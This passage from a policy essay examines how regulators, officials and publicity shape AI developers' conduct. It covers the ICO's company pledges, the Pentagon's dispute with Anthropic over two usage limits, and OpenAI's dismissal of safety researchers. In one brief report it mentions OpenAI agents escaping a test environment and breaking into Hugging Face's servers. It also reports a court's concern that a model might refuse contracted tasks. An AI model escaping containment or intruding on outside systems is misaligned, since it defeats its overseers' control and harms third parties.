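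Publishing the companies' promises probably did more to ensure that they were kept than to obtain them. Before publication on 8 October, Apple could have dropped its promise with only the ICO noticing. Now a journalist can check whether Apple's privacy documentation contains the promised passages. The ICO is also monitoring progress and has warned that it would intervene where companies "proceed without adequate safeguards". This combination of publicity and threatened intervention fits the enforcement pyramid.

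The ICO had an incentive to announce a success. In January 2026, two government ministers asked it for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation, and it published its response in May (ICO, 2026). A list of ten cooperative companies suits a regulator that has to show it can protect people without obstructing the industry. The list may be accurate, but this incentive is a reason to want details of each change before treating it as an achievement.

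### Targeting and durability compared with press condemnation

The ICO chose companies by risk and market share, so it reached some that rarely feature in scandals, such as Cohere and Stability AI. It also obtained promises from Apple, DeepSeek and Meta, none of which had signed the EU code when the Commission first published its list. Meta rejected the voluntary code, which it thought went beyond the law, but discussed its compliance with an existing law when the ICO approached it privately. Its refusal to sign therefore did not reflect a general unwillingness to deal with regulators.

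The ICO's list gives much less information about the harm than good reporting does. Reuters' tests of Grok produced a failure rate that others could compare with later results. A reader of the ICO's list cannot tell whether a company rewrote a paragraph or rebuilt its data filters. A score would help. Researchers contacted the companies they scored for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) to clarify their practices and encourage better disclosure. An official list could also combine private talks with published results, if the regulator were willing to show which companies had done least.

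Companies' promises to the ICO may outlast most responses to a scandal, because data protection law will still apply after the news is forgotten and updated documents take little effort to maintain. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. GDPRLocal expected final guidance in summer 2026, but Poireault still described the code as forthcoming in October. A second report that names each company again and shows which promises it has kept would be the clearest test of whether the promises last.

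Lists of cooperating firms may lose their effect as more of them appear. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to a human-centred approach to AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traces the principles to a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the text. Unlike the ICO, it cannot fine signatories that break their commitments. A company missing from a regulator's list can now point to its place on one whose organiser has no such power, and casual readers may not notice the difference.

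### Japan's law without fines

Japan relies on cooperation and reputation even without fines. Its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties for those that don't. Article 16 directs the government to analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights, and to respond with guidance, advice, information and other necessary measures. The Act does not mention publishing companies' names, but while it was still a bill, Japanese newspapers reported that the government intended to name companies in serious cases.

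In the cost model, such a law adds almost nothing to the legal threat (L), although Japan's privacy, copyright and criminal laws still apply to AI companies. Its effect depends on reputational loss (R), which is larger for a company that needs Japanese customers or government contracts than for an anonymous website abroad. The EU's list of signatories also carried no fine in its first year, but developers knew when the Commission would be able to impose one. A company that ignores guidance under Japan's Act cannot be fined for doing so unless parliament changes the law. The Act also sets out no procedure for naming a company, so the usual due-process objection applies.

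## Retaliation against critics and official pressure against safety limits

Most officials in the cases so far wanted developers to be more careful, but officials can use the same methods against a developer they consider too careful. Governments and companies can also punish people who expose faults. In 2026 the US president and defence secretary publicly attacked Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on military use of its models. The same year OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

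### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed some uses that an ordinary customer's did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking those requests. The fullest public history of the dispute over these limits is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

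At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

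Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would have a veto over the department. His argument has some merit, because nobody elected Anthropic to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. But the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that Anthropic would be a danger to national security under the first threat and essential to it under the second. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

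### Public attacks and formal measures

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and told military contractors to end all business with it. Both posts combined insults with orders, which have had different legal consequences.

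| Measure | Kind | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insults in the two posts | Public denunciation | Lawful in themselves, but evidence of motive in court |
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Order in a social media post | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Order in a social media post | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | Formal action | Struck down by Lin on 27 August |
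| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law | Formal action | Upheld 2–1 on appeal on 25 September; rehearing requested |

Hegseth's post went well beyond his legal powers. The 2010 law let him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but it did not let him forbid contractors to deal with that supplier elsewhere. Government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The public announcement still worried businesses that the formal designation did not affect, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it.

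Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It was suing over its losses, so it had reason to estimate high. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March.

### Where official criticism becomes coercion

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits this kind of pressure in the US. The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also threatened them with enforcement unless they dropped it, according to Axios' *Supreme Court sides with NRA over First Amendment lawsuit* (2024).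 MTSU's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* reports that, in the lower courts, a trial judge thought insurers could hear a "veiled threat", but an appeals court saw only permissible government speech.

The Supreme Court sided with the NRA. According to JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticise beliefs forcefully and try to persuade others to follow her lead, but may not use state power to punish or suppress views she dislikes. Under *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, an official violates the First Amendment through conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" for that purpose. The court ruled only that the NRA's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, not that Vullo had made the threats.

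Officials therefore have wide freedom to speak. A state attorney general may call a chatbot's answers to children disgraceful and warn that consumer law covers them. The warning becomes a problem if the official's real aim is to silence the company, even if the company has broken a law. The Supreme Court held that officials could not use enforcement to suppress the NRA's advocacy, even though some of the insurance it endorsed was illegal in New York.

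The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the distinction between convincing and coercing as subtle. Any criticism from a regulator carries some implied threat, since the regulator could act on it. A very strict test for coercion would stop officials from warning the public about real dangers, while a very loose one would let them use implied threats to get companies to comply. A company that complies quietly never brings the matter to court.

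*Vullo* also does not settle how far a developer's product choices count as speech. A demand that Meta stop its chatbots from flirting with children concerns a product more than an opinion, but a developer could argue that a chatbot's words are speech.

### Two courts on Anthropic's claim of retaliation

Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. The company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the company's speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

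Officials left unusually direct written evidence of their motive. A four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, justified the designation partly by citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits had been in place for two years without any recorded security concern. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that a new contract was "very close". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

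She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Under American courts' "stigma-plus" test, reputational harm alone is generally not enough for such a claim. The company must also have lost something to which it has a legal right. Anthropic met the test because it had lost the right to compete for government work. A developer that officials only insult would usually have no such claim, so the test does little to address Cortez's concern about damaging press releases.

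The case also shows why a hearing matters. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. At a hearing beforehand, Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. During the lawsuit, the government dropped the memo's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future versions.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted that second argument in its ruling on the 2018 law. In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Katsas also cited the danger of an "overly constrained" model shutting down during an operation, and the majority rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s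 blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement, because both courts considered whether the government had retaliated. The central dispute was whether a supplier's open refusal to allow certain uses is evidence that it might secretly sabotage them. That inference seems weak, since Anthropic had stated its limits openly and the Pentagon tested each model before using it. The majority's point about unpredictability is stronger, because tests cannot reveal everything a model will do. But that is true of every developer's models, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

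CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling could create more uncertainty for other contractors. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

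### Whether the pressure changed anything

Anthropic kept both limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) confirms, citing the appeals opinion, that the company had loosened its other terms for national security work. Private bargaining therefore won more concessions than public condemnation did, although Anthropic presumably first gave up the restrictions it cared about least.

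Under the cost model, the company should have given in to avoid losing several billion dollars. It probably refused partly on principle. It had also built its reputation on safety, so it could have lost staff and customers by giving in. Lin's injunction removed much of the legal threat within a month.

Anthropic's limits, however, no longer protected people to the extent that the Pentagon moved to other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater." Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

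The attack on Anthropic may have had its largest effect on other companies. Johnson found that OSHA's press releases made nearby employers safer, and publicly attacking one developer for its caution could similarly make others less cautious. Thirty-eight people working on AI told Lin's court that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Nobody has measured whether any developer has dropped a limit on military use, or decided not to propose one, because of what happened to Anthropic.

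Lin ruled that Anthropic's statements about its limits were protected speech, not that the government had to accept the limits. Her reasoning would therefore give less protection to a developer that refused the same contract without publicly explaining why, because retaliation would be harder to prove.

### OpenAI's dismissed researchers

Exposés about a developer's internal conduct usually depend on its staff, as when a leaked document revealed Meta's chatbot rules. In October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied dismissing them over safety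 concerns or for speaking out.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also gives the researchers' account, which differs from the company's. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate a serious incident, but that talking to METR was his job. In that incident, in July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

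Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the company's rules. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including some that could help an attacker, and it may owe the researchers some confidentiality about the dismissals. But employees who do not know which message broke the rules may avoid sending harmless ones too. The researchers said the company's communications had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If that is true, outside evaluators could learn less even if every dismissal was justified.

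### Whether criticism brought in outside assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Including METR suggests that OpenAI did not object to its involvement, although the company may have wanted more control over what OpenAI staff told METR.

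Criticism of the dismissals is unlikely to have produced the agreements, given the order of events. OpenAI already used outside testers, and in May it had published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on how to evaluate models. The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep an existing promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

The White House also applied pressure. On 29 September, two days before the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. OpenAI's announcement came about six weeks after news of the dismissals and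 six weeks before that deadline, so its timing fits either explanation. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to act, because Anthropic had given six METR staff employee-like access in October.

Criticism may still have brought the announcement forward or improved its terms. Drafts from September would help settle this, since any protection for assessors that OpenAI added in October could plausibly be a response to the dispute. The accord is not binding and carries no statutory fine, but its signatories had reason to keep their promises because they had seen what the same administration did to Anthropic.

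### Visa bans and lawsuits against critics

In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner and a leading advocate of the Digital Services Act. The other four worked for campaign groups: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid.

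The State Department's complaint about Breton resembles the one in *Vullo*. Shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Trump on X in August 2024, Breton, who was still a commissioner, wrote to Musk to remind him of the platform's legal duties. The complaint is much weaker against the campaigners, who could not fine or block anyone and could only publish evidence and ask others to act on it.

The ban did not stop Ahmed's group from publishing its estimate of Grok's sexualised images the following month. Ahmed was already living in the US as a permanent resident, and a federal judge temporarily barred the authorities from detaining him. A researcher who needed a visa to work in the US would have had more to fear.

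Companies have also sued their critics. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how the group collected data for its reports on hate speech. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

X's suit against Media Matters, an American media watchdog, raised a more serious question about testing. In November 2023 the group published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts, and several advertisers stopped spending. X accused it of manufacturing the results by following only extremists and large brands and refreshing the page until the pairings appeared. Like CCTV's Apollo-9 demonstration, a test of this kind does not show how often ordinary users would see the failure. X could have informed advertisers better by publishing its own figures than by suing. Media Matters laid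 off staff in 2024 and blamed the cost of its legal battles.

Both suits concerned a social network rather than an AI model, but researchers who test chatbots face similar risks when they create test accounts or collect large numbers of outputs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a test costs $50,000, publishing it carries a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit, and a successful defence costs $2 million. The expected legal cost is $200,000, four times the cost of the test, even if the tester is certain to win. A large news organisation such as Reuters, whose questions xAI merely dismissed with "Legacy Media Lies", can absorb that risk. A small charity may decide not to publish, even without the state direction that limits what Chinese media can expose.

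Fewer tests would make other changes less likely to last. In the earlier worked example, the firm kept its change when the monthly chance of a retest was above 40 per cent. If fear of lawsuits reduced that chance from 50 to 30 per cent, the firm would save money by quietly undoing the change.
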